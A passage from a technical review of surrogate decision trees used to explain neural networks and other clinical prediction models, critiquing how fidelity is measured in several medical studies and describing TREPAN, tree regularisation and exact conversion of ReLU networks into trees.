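The texts give no height limit either. The 2024 version describes a tree that keeps splitting until every group contains only one class. For 33 tumour types, such a tree needs at least 33 leaves, so its height must be at least 6, because a tree of height 5 has at most 32 leaves. In practice it would probably be much larger. Filtering the rules afterwards shortens the explanation, but the clinician then no longer sees the whole tree.

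The study also lacks a comparison with k random genes, as does the eating study. This control is especially important for tumour types because many of them arise in different organs, and thousands of genes are more active in some organs than in others.

López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, designed such a comparison for a network that ranks genes by attention. They train a simple classifier, logistic regression, on the top 10, 50, 100 or 500 genes, and repeat this with five random draws of genes and with rankings from a random forest and a standard statistical test. They also include a classifier that uses every gene. Each method ranks the genes without seeing the test patients. The design would transfer directly to trees, but it scores the classifiers against the true labels, so it measures how well the genes predict those labels rather than fidelity to the network.

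López-García and colleagues also explain why finding familiar genes can be weak evidence. On breast cancer data, their network's top genes included members of PAM50, a set of 50 genes that doctors use to sort these tumours into subtypes. But the data set's labels had been assigned using PAM50, so the network had partly recovered the definition of its own labels. The doctoral thesis behind the earlier work, *Interpreting black-box machine learning models with decision rules and knowledge graph reasoning* (Karim, 2022), has a related problem. It checked important genes against a database of facts from the scientific literature, which can show that a gene is a plausible sign of a cancer, but not that the network used it.

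*Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction* (Ciaperoni, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) selected genes with Boruta, a program that shuffles each gene's values across samples and keeps the real genes that are more useful than most of the shuffled ones. This left about 700 to 2,700 of 18,174 genes, depending on the drug. Beating shuffled genes is easier than beating randomly chosen real genes, because shuffling destroys any link to the outcome.

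The study then fitted small surrogate models to the behaviour of a LightGBM forest around individual cell samples and measured their fidelity. Because the forest is not a neural network, the study provides little evidence about networks, but it gives an idea of how long gene rules can get. One rule for resistance to the cancer drug erlotinib uses six genes.

### Turning latent features back into measurements

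In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) connect latent features to measurements, a step that Karim and colleagues leave out. They train a transformer, a network built from attention layers, to summarise each patient in 16 to 128 latent features. A decision tree trained on these features yields rules that a doctor cannot interpret, such as "feature 5 is above 0.44 and feature 11 is at most −0.21".

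To translate a rule, they score each measurement x by how strongly it affects the latent features z in the rule, |∂z/∂x| · |x|, and average this score with the attention x receives. They then train a tree of height 2 on the five highest-scoring measurements to predict whether a patient satisfies the latent rule, so this time the training target comes from the network. The rule above became "glucose above 127.5 mg/dL and body mass index above 29.8", which predicts diabetes.

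However, they scored both rules against the true diagnoses and did not report how often the two rules agreed. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of sick and healthy patients that a rule classifies correctly. As with the eating trees, the difference between the two rules' scores sets a lower limit on how often they disagree. The last column gives this limit, averaged over the two classes.

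| Data set | Latent rules | Translated rules | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.985 | 0.717 | 27% |
| Diabetes, Pima women | 0.610 | 0.779 | 17% |
| Diabetes, US survey | 0.549 | 0.758 | 21% |
| Hospital readmission | 0.526 | 0.753 | 23% |

On three of these data sets, the translated rules performed better than the original latent rules. That is useful for diagnosis, but it suggests that the translation wasn't faithful. The translated rules also applied to 15% to 40% of patients, compared with 5% to 15% for the latent rules, so many of the patients they covered can't have satisfied the latent rules.

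Lotfian Delouee and colleagues attribute the loss on heart disease to the two-condition limit, since two conditions can't reproduce a pattern spread over many measurements. They also caution that the latent score of 0.985 may be partly due to luck, because the data set has only 303 patients.

A more basic problem with the translated heart rule is that it seems to be backwards, perhaps because two class labels were swapped. It predicts disease when the maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression is at most 1.4. ST depression is a drop in part of the ECG during exercise, and a large drop suggests that the heart is short of blood. A cardiologist would expect diseased patients to have more ST depression and a lower maximum heart rate. The rule has only two conditions, so a cardiologist could spot the problem at a glance.

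## Small trees trained to copy clinical models: infection sensors and heart patients

Few of the trees described so far were trained on a model's outputs, and the medical studies rarely reported how often the tree and the model agreed. Three recent medical studies did both, but none of their trees copies a neural network.

*Hybrid Explainable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Sensor‐Based Detection of Metritis‐Causing Bacteria* (Safak, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses gas sensors to detect bacteria in the uteruses of cows, and its trees copy boosted forests. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* (Santana, Katayama and colleagues, 2026) predicts which heart-failure patients would benefit from a drug, and its trees copy linear models. *Interpretable Heart Disease Prediction via a Weighted Ensemble Model* (Hasnat, Jobayer and colleagues, 2025) combines two boosted forests with a convolutional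 network, but its tree copies only one of the forests.

| Study | Model that the tree copies | Height of the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safak and colleagues | Boosted forests, one per bacterium | 2 to 10 | 77.2–94.2% |
| Santana and colleagues | Linear models, one per drug trial | At most 3 | 77.6–82.3% |
| Hasnat and colleagues | LightGBM, a boosted forest | 4 as printed | 89.9% |

Surrogates for neural networks are rare in medicine. The review *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found that only 5 of 305 studies simplified a model into rules or another surrogate. At least small networks can be simplified this way. *NeuroRule* (2026) describes turning a network with two small hidden layers, trained on a US health survey, into a set of rules.

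Networks may also be harder to copy. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model and a human analyst each wrote surrogates for 32 clinical models. The language model's surrogates had an average error of 0.126 in log-odds across all the models and 0.269 for the neural networks, the worst group. For a patient with a risk near 50%, those errors are about 3 and 7 percentage points. The researchers had expected the tree-based models to be the hardest to copy. These surrogates were not decision trees, but the result is a reason to expect somewhat lower fidelity if the three clinical studies were repeated with networks.

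*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) fitted a tree to a neural network for controlling electricity grids. The tree had a height of 18 and 100 leaves, and it picked the same action as the network in 78.3% of test situations. This task was harder than copying a yes-or-no diagnosis because the network had more than two actions to choose from, but a clinician still would not want to read a tree of that size.

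### Seven readings out of nine

Safak and colleagues examined 489 uteruses from a slaughterhouse. A device drew gas from each one and recorded 17 measurements, and a laboratory then identified the bacteria. Many of the sensors responded to the same gases, so the researchers first removed measurements that the others could predict. They used the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of a measurement's variation that the other measurements account for. The hydrogen sensor had a VIF of 571, which means that the others predicted 99.8% of its variation. The researchers removed the measurement with the highest VIF, recalculated the rest, and repeated this until every value was below 5. Nine readings remained: seven from gas sensors, plus temperature and humidity.

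They then trained a separate model for each of seven kinds of bacteria and ranked the nine readings in three ways. The first used Shapley values. The second used partial dependence, which sets a reading to the same value in every case and tracks how the average prediction changes as that value varies. The third used accumulated local effects, which adds up the effects of small changes in a reading among cases that already have similar values.

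For each ranking, the researchers trained a decision tree to copy the boosted model's outputs using only the top seven readings. They chose the tree's height, between 2 and 10, by cross-validation on the training cases, then measured fidelity on the fifth of the cases they had set aside. The 21 fidelity scores ranged from 0.772 to 0.942.

These scores are good evidence that a single tree can often imitate a boosted forest on this task. They do little to show which ranking is more useful, because choosing seven of nine readings leaves out only two. Any two of the 36 possible sets share at least five readings, and a random set would contain 5.4 of the top seven on average. With a limit of three readings, two rankings could select entirely different ones, and fidelity would be a much better test of the rankings.

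In the published importance scores for *Clostridium*, all three methods ranked the same seven readings highest and dropped humidity and one gas sensor. Yet the three fidelities were 0.772, 0.785 and 0.854. The tree builder receives the attributes without their ranking, so the ranking can't explain the difference. Safak and colleagues may have recalculated the importance scores for this test, or cross-validation may have chosen trees of different heights (they don't report the heights). A gap of eight points between two methods in this study therefore doesn't show that one method chose better attributes.

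Some of the test cases also seem to have been synthetic. Infected uteruses were in the minority, so the researchers created 200 or 300 synthetic infected cases per bacterium, each with values between those of similar real cases. They say they kept these out of the classifiers' test set. But the published fidelities match whole numbers of cases out of 137, 138 or 158, a fifth of each enlarged data set, and not out of 98, a fifth of the real uteruses. For example, 0.906 is 125 out of 138, while the nearest fractions of 98 are 0.898 and 0.908. If this inference is right, about three in ten test cases were synthetic, and the trees' fidelity on real uteruses is unknown.

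### Equal fidelity, unequal faithfulness

Safak and colleagues also tested whether the models depended on the readings that each ranking put first. They shuffled one reading among the cases, measured how far the boosted model's accuracy fell, and averaged this over 30 shuffles. They did the same for each of the seven readings. Their faithfulness score is the rank correlation between the importance scores and these falls in accuracy. With seven readings it is

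ρ = 1 − Σd² / 56

where d is the difference between a reading's place in one order and its place in the other. The score is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The results ranged from 0.036 to 0.929, a far wider spread than that of the fidelities.

For *Fusobacterium necrophorum*, two rankings gave trees with exactly the same fidelity, but one ranking was much more faithful than the other.

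| Place | Shapley values | Accumulated local effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carbon dioxide | Nitrogen dioxide |
| 2 | Nitrogen dioxide | Formaldehyde |
| 3 | Oxygen | Temperature |
| 4 | Temperature | Carbon dioxide |
| 5 | Formaldehyde | Oxygen |
| 6 | Broad organic-gas sensor | Broad organic-gas sensor |
| 7 | Mixed-gas sensor | Air-quality sensor |
| **Fidelity of the tree** | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| **Faithfulness of the ranking** | 0.857 | 0.357 |

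The two lists share six of their seven readings, so the tree builders had almost the same material to work with, and the trees unsurprisingly agreed with the model equally often. The faithfulness score depends on the order of the readings, which differs considerably. The squared differences in rank add up to 8 for the Shapley ranking and 36 for the other, which gives scores of 0.857 and 0.357. A random order of seven readings would score at least 0.857 about once in 80 tries and at least 0.357 more than once in five.

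A vet who trusted the second ranking would conclude that the model relied mainly on nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde. The shuffling test gives little support for that conclusion, and the vet could not have seen the problem from the tree's high fidelity. With a limit of two attributes, the choice of ranking would have mattered more, because one tree would have been limited to carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, and the other to nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde.

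The method with the highest fidelity can differ from the one with the highest faithfulness. For *Staphylococcus aureus*, the tree based on Shapley values had a fidelity of 0.899 and the one based on partial dependence 0.877, a difference of three cases out of 138. But the Shapley tree's faithfulness was only 0.429, compared with 0.929 for the partial dependence tree. Safak and colleagues chose partial dependence here, which seems right, although they acknowledge that choosing a method by these scores doesn't independently prove it is the best one.

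However, a low faithfulness score doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) ran similar tests on explanations taken directly from decision trees that classified images. These explanations were correct by construction, so they should have had perfect scores. Two of the tests gave them averages of 0.298 and 0.487, probably because altering an image produces inputs unlike any in the training data. Shuffling can also produce such inputs, by combining one cow's oxygen reading with another cow's carbon dioxide. Safak and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy, not the number of changed outputs, so a reading would look unimportant if shuffling it changed many of the model's answers but corrected as many as it made wrong.

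Safak and colleagues ranked the readings by shuffling them in the boosted model, so their ranking doesn't measure how much the surrogate tree relies on each one. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes a more direct check in its guide to evaluating explanations. The same attribution method is applied to the original model and the surrogate, and the evaluator counts how many top attributes they share for the same input. Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral propose a measure called ShapGAP for the same purpose in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*. None of the three clinical studies reports such a comparison.

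### What 80% agreement means for 100 patients

Santana and colleagues studied heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. Trials of drugs for this condition have often shown no average benefit, perhaps because a drug helps some patients and harms others. For each of four trials, the researchers first modelled how patients would fare regardless of treatment. They then fitted a second linear model to what was left over, to find the characteristics that changed the effect of the drug. A patient's predicted benefit is

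benefit = β + Σ βⱼxⱼ

where β is the average effect of the drug, xⱼ a characteristic such as diabetes, and βⱼ the amount by which that characteristic raises or lowers the benefit.

Nobody can observe this benefit in a single patient, because each patient receives either the drug or the placebo. The tree therefore has no true labels and must learn from the model. For each trial, the researchers trained a tree of height 3 or less to predict the model's scores, and required each leaf to hold at least 5% of the patients.

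| Drug | First test in the tree | R² with the model | Agreement on high or low benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone | Diabetes | 0.665 | 78.8% |
| Isosorbide mononitrate | Insulin use | 0.642 | 82.3% |
| Inorganic nitrite | Blood urea nitrogen | 0.587 | 77.6% |
| Sildenafil | Swelling (in the text) or diabetes (in the figure) | 0.540 | 80.6% |

An agreement of 80% means that in a group of 100 patients, the tree and the model disagree on 20, where one predicts a high benefit and the other a low one. The path through the tree can't explain the model's answer for these 20 patients, because it leads to a different answer. A doctor who sees only the tree can't tell which patients they are. If the software shows both outputs, the doctor can at least disregard the tree when they conflict. For the other 80 patients, the tree and the model give the same answer but may reach it for different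 reasons.

The 20% of patients for whom the tree and the model disagree may also come mostly from one group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant differences in fidelity between subgroups, generally largest on a data set with five racial groups. An overall fidelity of 80% could mean, for example, 90% for half of the patients and 70% for the other half.

Santana and colleagues seem to have split patients at the median, so half of them count as "high benefit". The tree's 80% agreement with the model is therefore clearly better than the 50% that a tree with no tests would get by always predicting "high".

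But for spironolactone, a single test for diabetes does equally well. Among the patients who took the drug, the model put 854 in the low-benefit group, of whom 525 had diabetes, and 855 in the high-benefit group, of whom 823 did not. Sorting patients by diabetes alone would therefore match the model for 525 + 823 = 1,348 of these 1,709 patients, or 78.9%. The full tree, with up to seven tests, scored 78.8%. The two figures cover somewhat different patients, since the tree was trained on 1,536 people from both arms of the trial, but the later tests evidently add little to the score.

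The printed tree suggests why. It predicts a benefit in every leaf for patients without diabetes and harm for those with diabetes. If the cutoff between high and low is near zero, the tests after the diabetes split can't change which side of it a patient falls on. They still help predict the size of the benefit or harm, which raises R². This also explains how the sildenafil tree could have the lowest R² of the four but the second-highest agreement.

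### The baseline for a rare diagnosis

Hasnat and colleagues report a higher fidelity, 89.9%, but a trivial tree would also score higher on their data. They used survey answers from 229,781 Americans, 10.3% of whom reported heart disease or a heart attack. Their final model averages the predicted probabilities from LightGBM (weighted 70%), XGBoost (20%) and the convolutional network (10%). They trained the surrogate tree on LightGBM's outputs for the 45,957 people in the test set.

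The baseline is how often a tree that never flags anyone would agree with LightGBM, so it depends on how many people LightGBM flags. Hasnat and colleagues don't report this number, but it follows from other figures. Out of 1,000 people, 103 have heart disease, and LightGBM finds 62.5% of them, or 64 people. Only 31.6% of the people it flags have the disease, so it must flag about 204, which gives a baseline of about 80%. The published accuracy of 72% doesn't fit these figures, perhaps because it belongs to a different cut-off for the predicted risk. That accuracy and another published score together imply that LightGBM flags about 35% of people, which gives a baseline of 65%.

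The last column of this table shows how much of the gap between the baseline and perfect agreement each tree closes.

| Tree | Flagged or rated high by the model | Agreement of a tree with no tests | Reported fidelity | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone | 50% | 50% | 78.8% | 58% |
| Heart disease, if LightGBM flags 35% | 35% | 65% | 89.9% | 71% |
| Heart disease, if LightGBM flags 20% | 20% | 80% | 89.9% | 50% |

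The heart-disease tree may be slightly worse than the spironolactone tree once the baseline is taken into account, even though its fidelity score is much higher (89.9% versus 78.8%). *DeforestVis* (2023), which describes a tool for building surrogates from single-test trees, uses the same kind of score and warns that it may be inadequate when one class is rare or when some errors are more serious than others.

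Both problems apply to screening for heart disease. At a fidelity of 89.9%, the tree disagrees with LightGBM on about ten of every 100 people. If LightGBM flags 20 of them for further tests and all ten disagreements are among those 20, the tree misses half of the people flagged. If all ten are among the other 80, the tree flags the same 20 people plus ten more. Fidelity is the same in both cases, so Hasnat and colleagues would need to report it separately for the people LightGBM flags and those it doesn't.

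The 89.9% score may come from a taller tree than the one shown, because Hasnat and colleagues report the score and then describe the tree as pruned to a height of 4 "for clarity". They also trained and scored the tree on the same people. This would hardly matter for a tree of height 4, which has at most 16 leaves and an average of nearly 2,900 people in each, but a much taller tree could partly memorise the model's answers.

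The tree is also a poor guide to the combined model the study recommends. Based on the published precision and recall, the combined model flags about 34 people in 100 and LightGBM about 20, so the two must disagree on at least 13 at these settings. Some of that difference probably comes from the choice of cut-off. The network has little weight in the combined model and no influence on the tree, so this tree provides no evidence about how well trees can explain neural networks.

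### Rules that reach the clinician

A surrogate tree's fidelity is useful only if the clinician receives that tree, or something shown to behave like it. Safak and colleagues give vets written summaries and don't print the trees themselves. According to one summary, the model supports a prediction of *E. coli* if oxygen, humidity, air quality and nitrogen dioxide "show high XAI [explainable AI] contributions".

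The researchers set the thresholds in these summaries by multiplying the importance score of each of the top four readings by 0.7. Oxygen scored 0.300 for *E. coli*, so its threshold is 0.21. This number isn't a gas concentration, so a vet can't compare a sensor reading with it. The importance scores also describe the model's behaviour across the whole data set, so they are the same for every cow. Safak and colleagues say that the summaries are not diagnostic rules and were not tested for accuracy, coverage or fidelity. The fidelity of up to 94% therefore applies to the trees, which the reader is not shown.

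Santana and colleagues do print their trees, with thresholds in ordinary clinical units, such as a blood urea nitrogen level of 37.5 milligrams per decilitre. Hasnat and colleagues use rescaled values, so their tree contains a test for an age of at most 0.78. *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation*, a study of children treated for kidney stones with shock waves, has the same problem. Its tree has a height of 4 and 13 leaves, and its predictions match those of a boosted forest in 84.4% of cases. One rule predicts a high risk of a blockage by stone fragments if, among other things, the child's standardised age is above −0.52. The leaf for that rule also contains only six children, three of whom had a blockage.

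Santana and colleagues tested their full model much more thoroughly than their trees. In the spironolactone trial, patients with a high predicted benefit improved 2.4 points more on the drug than on placebo on a quality-of-life questionnaire, while those with a low predicted benefit improved 4.8 points less. When the researchers shuffled the treatment assignments, a difference this large between the groups was very rare (p = 0.001). They did not repeat the test with patients grouped by the tree. The tree groups about a fifth of patients differently from the full model, so the difference might well be smaller. The researchers already have the data to check this, and the result would be more useful to doctors than the fidelity score.

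The sildenafil tree shows why someone should also check the attributes. Its first test is for swelling in the text but for diabetes in the figure. According to the study's list of variables, the sildenafil model did not select diabetes. If the printed tree is the one that scored 80.6%, it begins with an attribute that the model doesn't use. The tree also predicts harm for every patient without diabetes, which is odd because diabetes was more common among patients with a low predicted benefit. The most likely explanation is that the figure shows a tree from another version of the analysis, which a doctor relying on the figure could not know.

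Even a correctly printed tree doesn't show which attribute matters most. Hasnat and colleagues call their tree's first test, body mass index multiplied by high blood pressure, the most critical single factor. In *Enhanced machine learning and hybrid ensemble approaches for Coronary Heart Disease prediction*, which used similar survey questions, the surrogate tree begins with physical activity. The trees copy different models, so each could describe its own model accurately. But when several attributes carry overlapping information, a small change in the data can also put a different one first.

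### Copying a network without copying its advantage

Eshbaugh found that a surrogate can agree closely with a network that predicts quantities and still lose what made the network worth using. These surrogates were linear formulas, but the argument applies to any simple copy, including a tree. For each data set, Eshbaugh compared a network, a linear regression trained on the true values, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs. Eshbaugh measured fidelity as the R² between the surrogate's predictions and the network's, as in the gene-expression study.

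On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs.

| Model | R² with the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear regression trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, yet it predicted costs less accurately than a regression trained without the network. The network explained only 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than the regression did, and the 8% of variation in its predictions that the surrogate missed could contain most of that advantage. The surrogate can also copy some of the network's errors, which the regression avoids because it is trained on the true costs.

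Fidelity was no better as a guide when the data changed. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices on data from only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate imitated the network equally well in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, with a fidelity of about 0.65 in both. However, its typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller in the top tenth, where the network had become unreliable. In the bottom tenth, fidelity dropped to 0.29. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the original study could face either problem.

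Suppose a network diagnoses 85 of 100 patients correctly and a simple risk score gets 80 right. A surrogate tree with 90% fidelity disagrees with the network on ten patients. If the network was right about all ten, the tree is right about only 75, fewer than the risk score. Those ten could include every patient for whom the network improved on the score, in which case the tree would explain the easy cases but not the ones that justified using a network.

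A researcher could check for this by measuring fidelity only on patients for whom the network and the simple score give different answers. If the tree's answers mostly match the score's, the tree has not captured what the network adds. The check also needs a network that is clearly better than the simple alternative. In the heart-disease survey, LightGBM ranked a random sick person above a random healthy one 83.85% of the time, and logistic regression, a much simpler model, did so 83.55% of the time. With so small a difference, a clinic could use the logistic regression itself, or a small tree trained on the diagnoses, and would not need a surrogate.

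## Trees that match a network more closely: training for small trees and exact conversion

Besides choosing better attributes, anyone who has the network can raise a surrogate's fidelity by running the network on new inputs, retraining it, or building a tree directly from its weights.

Craven and Shavlik took the first of these routes with TREPAN, which has the network label artificial cases. The cases used for a test deep in the tree satisfy all the earlier tests on that path. TREPAN also uses fidelity to decide where to grow next. For each leaf, it multiplies the share of cases that reach the leaf by the share of those on which the leaf and the network disagree, then expands the leaf with the highest product. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and disagrees on 10% of them (0.04) is expanded before one that receives 5% and disagrees on half (0.025). In the experiments, growth stopped at 15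 tests, the number in a full tree of height 4.

Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% on four data sets and was 94.1% for heart disease. The published accuracies for heart disease were about 84.5% for the network and 81.8% for the tree. Combined with 94.1% agreement, these imply that both misclassified about 13.9% of patients. The network misclassified about 15.5% in total, so the tree repeated roughly nine in ten of its mistakes. Some of those patients were probably hard for any model, but this is still much better evidence that the tree copied the network than the medical studies in the previous sections provide.

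TREPAN also kept the trees small. On 20,000 stretches of DNA, its tree used 10 tests and was slightly more accurate than a conventional tree that used 155. But the networks had only one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of at most 40 units. TREPAN draws each attribute's value separately, so an artificial patient can combine values that never occur together in a real one, and the network's outputs for such patients also influence the tree.

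### Penalising a network for needing a long tree

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, changed the network instead. Many networks can do a task about equally well, and a small tree can follow some of them more easily than others. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Wu and colleagues add a penalty:

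Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λΩ(θ)

Here yₙ is the true label of case n, ŷₙ is the network's output for that case, and θ is all the network's weights. Ω is the average path length of a tree that copies the network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To calculate Ω, they run the network on a set of cases, turn its outputs into yes or no, and fit a tree to those answers. They then average the number of tests that each case passes through. This average can be much lower than the tree's height. One of their printed trees, which predicts whether an intensive-care patient is on a ventilator, has a height of 6. But 67% of the hourly patient records reach a leaf after one test and another 26% after three, so the average is 1.8.

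Wu and colleagues chose the average because a reader follows one path at a time. They also tried penalising the total number of tests, with worse results. As they raised that penalty, training tended to jump from a large, accurate tree to a tiny, inaccurate one.

The path length is hard to minimise with gradient-based training. A slight change in one weight usually doesn't change the copied tree, but a slightly larger one alters it abruptly, so the path length has no useful gradient.

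Wu and colleagues get around this with a second, smaller network that predicts the path length from the first network's weights. During training, they record the first network's weights at successive steps, measure the true path length for each set, and train the second network on these pairs. Its prediction varies smoothly, so they can substitute it for Ω and use its gradient to train the first network towards shorter trees.

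The first network's weights keep changing, so the second network's predictions go out of date. In the clinical experiments, the researchers retrained the second network every 25 steps. They also gave it extra examples, such as networks with random weights, because one new example per step was too few. All this raised the time for one pass through the sepsis data from 822 to 2,015 seconds.

### Trees for sepsis and HIV

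The sepsis data came from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hourly record held 35 vital signs and laboratory results, and the network predicted five outcomes at once. The HIV data covered 53,236 patients, with 40 measurements taken every four to six months and 15 outcomes to predict. Both networks were recurrent, meaning they process a sequence step by step and carry information forward.

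Wu and colleagues compared their penalty with two standard penalties on large weights, and with trees trained on the true outcomes. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it. When the trees had similar path lengths, networks trained with their penalty had a higher AUC than networks trained with the standard penalties, by 0.05 to 0.15 for sepsis and by 0.03 to 0.15 for one HIV outcome.

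However, the sepsis gains are for average path lengths of 20 to 30. Wu and colleagues consider trees with path lengths above 20 almost impossible for a person to understand, and suggest that up to 10 may be manageable. They found better sepsis networks at 10 or below too, but show the size of the gain only in graphs. The HIV gain was for path lengths of 10 to 15, just above the manageable range. On speech recordings, they could cut the path length only from 60 to 30 before losing too much accuracy.

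Fidelity on the ten clinical outcomes ranged from 81.4% to 93.4%. For four of them, the paper prints a sepsis tree from a network with a strong penalty. Each box in a tree shows how many training records the network placed in each class. Readers can use these counts to calculate how often the tree agrees with the network, and how often a tree with no tests would.

| Outcome | Reported fidelity on test patients | Printed tree, training records | Tree with no tests, training records |
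|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 81.4% | 97.6% | 65.0% |
| Death within 90 days | 88.5% | 97.9% | 93.6% |
| Ventilator | 90.1% | 98.0% | 85.1% |
| Highest dose of vasopressors | 92.6% | 99.0% | 98.4% |

The printed trees match their network almost perfectly, so the penalty clearly worked on the training records. The lower test figures are harder to explain, because every leaf had to hold at least 1,000 records, which leaves little room for memorising. The reported figures may belong to networks with a weaker penalty, or the 294 test patients may have been unusual. If the figures do belong to the printed trees, a tree with no splits could have scored higher on two of the four outcomes.

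Wu and colleagues showed the trees to a sepsis specialist, who thought the ventilator tree used sensible attributes. The tree for death in hospital puzzled him because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure. The researchers took this as a hint that the data lacked an important variable.

A simpler explanation is that the printed trees have their "on" and "off" labels swapped. As printed, the vasopressor tree predicts the highest dose for 98.6% of records. The only exceptions are patients with acidic blood, lower blood pressure, reduced consciousness and a high white-cell count, who would be most likely to need it. Swapping the labels makes both trees medically plausible.

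### The network is no longer the same one

Tree regularisation changes the network that the tree explains. If Zhang and colleagues applied it to their eating network, they would have to retrain the network, and the new tree would not be evidence of how the original network made its decisions. The old saliency maps might not fit the retrained network either. The method therefore suits a hospital that is still developing a model better than one that wants to audit a model already in use.

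A strong penalty can also remove the reason for using a network. In tests on images, accuracy fell towards that of an ordinary tree as the penalty increased. Wu and colleagues therefore consider perfect fidelity undesirable, since they want the network to handle difficult cases in ways that a small tree can't. But the tree doesn't explain what the network does in those cases. Wu and colleagues suggest checking whether the tree and the network agree for each patient, and taking more care when they don't.

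Trees copied from the penalised networks predicted one sepsis outcome, vasopressor use, better than trees of similar path length trained on the true outcomes. A hospital could therefore use the copied tree by itself, and its fidelity to the network would no longer matter because the tree would replace the network.

The penalty also made the trees more consistent. On artificial data, seven of ten training runs from different starting weights produced the same tree, and the other three produced similar ones. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. Saliency maps can also change when a network is retrained, as Arends and colleagues showed in their ECG experiments.

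When one small tree can't match the whole network, Wu and colleagues fit a separate tree for each group of patients that doctors already distinguish. The penalty then concentrates on the groups with the longest average paths, so training can't shorten the overall average by neglecting one group. For sepsis, they divided patients into three groups by a standard score of organ failure. In the group with the highest scores, the ventilator tree tests only whether the patient scores 12.9 or less on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. This one test matches the network on all 11,903 records counted in the printed tree. The fidelity of such grouped trees averaged 89% over six data sets.

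### A network as a tree of on and off units

None of these trees is guaranteed to match the network on a new patient. Exact conversion can guarantee this because it builds the tree from the network's own units. Many networks use ReLU units, which calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to one weighted sum of the original inputs, because the units that are off add nothing.

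An invented example network has two inputs, x and y, and two ReLU units. Unit A calculates x − y and unit B calculates x + y − 4. The network's score is A + 2B − 1, and the network outputs "yes" if the score is positive.

| Unit A | Unit B | Inputs that lead here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x ≤ y and x + y ≤ 4 | −1 |
| On | Off | x > y and x + y ≤ 4 | x − y − 1 |
| Off | On | x ≤ y and x + y > 4 | 2x + 2y − 9 |
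| On | On | x > y and x + y > 4 | 3x + y − 9 |

The equivalent tree first tests whether x > y and then whether x + y > 4. Each of its four leaves holds one of the formulas. When x is 3 and y is 2, both units are on and each outputs 1, so the network's score is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. The formula in the last row also gives 9 + 2 − 9 = 2.

Units in later layers also reduce to tests on the original inputs, but the weights in those tests differ between branches because they depend on which earlier units are on.

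Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* that the method also works for convolutional and recurrent networks. It is exact for ReLU and other units whose output is made of straight-line pieces, and approximate for units with a curved response. In their experiments, the tree's outputs matched the network's to within rounding error.

The trouble is size. Every hidden unit adds a level to the tree and can double the number of branches.

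| Network | Hidden units | Largest possible number of on-off patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2 | 4 |
| Layers of 8 and 4 units | 12 | 4,096 |
| Layers of 64 and 32 units | 96 | about 8 × 10²⁸ |

Monke and colleagues used networks of the last two sizes in their tests. Their program, RENTT, builds only the branches that at least one case in the data reaches. Each case has one pattern, so the tree can't have more leaves than there are cases. They project from results on smaller networks that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier program would need over 10²³ gigabytes.

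Even the improved figures are a problem for networks that read scans or ECGs. In a convolutional layer, every cell of every feature map counts as a unit, so one layer with 64 maps of 14 by 14 cells has 12,544 units. RENTT doesn't yet handle convolutional networks in practice, although its theory covers them.

Leaving out unused branches also weakens the guarantee. If a new patient produces an on-off pattern that no earlier case had, the tree has no path for that patient. The program needs the original network to add the missing branch, so a clinic would have to keep both.

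### Exact but unreadable

A complete tree would still be hard to read because each test combines many attributes. If a heart-disease network has 13 inputs and 12 hidden units, each path contains up to 12 tests, and each test can use a weighted sum of all 13 inputs. A cardiologist can judge a test for a heart rate above 149, but not one that adds 0.3 times age to 1.2 times blood pressure and 11 other terms. For this reason, Monke and colleagues call their own trees "too complex to understand".

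Splitting each combined test into simple ones doesn't solve the problem. The test x > y divides the inputs along a slanted line, which simple tests such as x > 3 can only approximate with a staircase of vertical and horizontal steps. A closer match needs more steps, and the trees in the clinical studies are readable partly because they leave most of them out.

Monke and colleagues therefore reduce the tree to importance scores. For a single case, they multiply each input by its weight in the leaf's formula. In the example, x contributes 3 × 3 = 9 and y contributes 1 × 2 = 2. These weights are also the gradients of the network's score, so the products equal gradient times input, one of the saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

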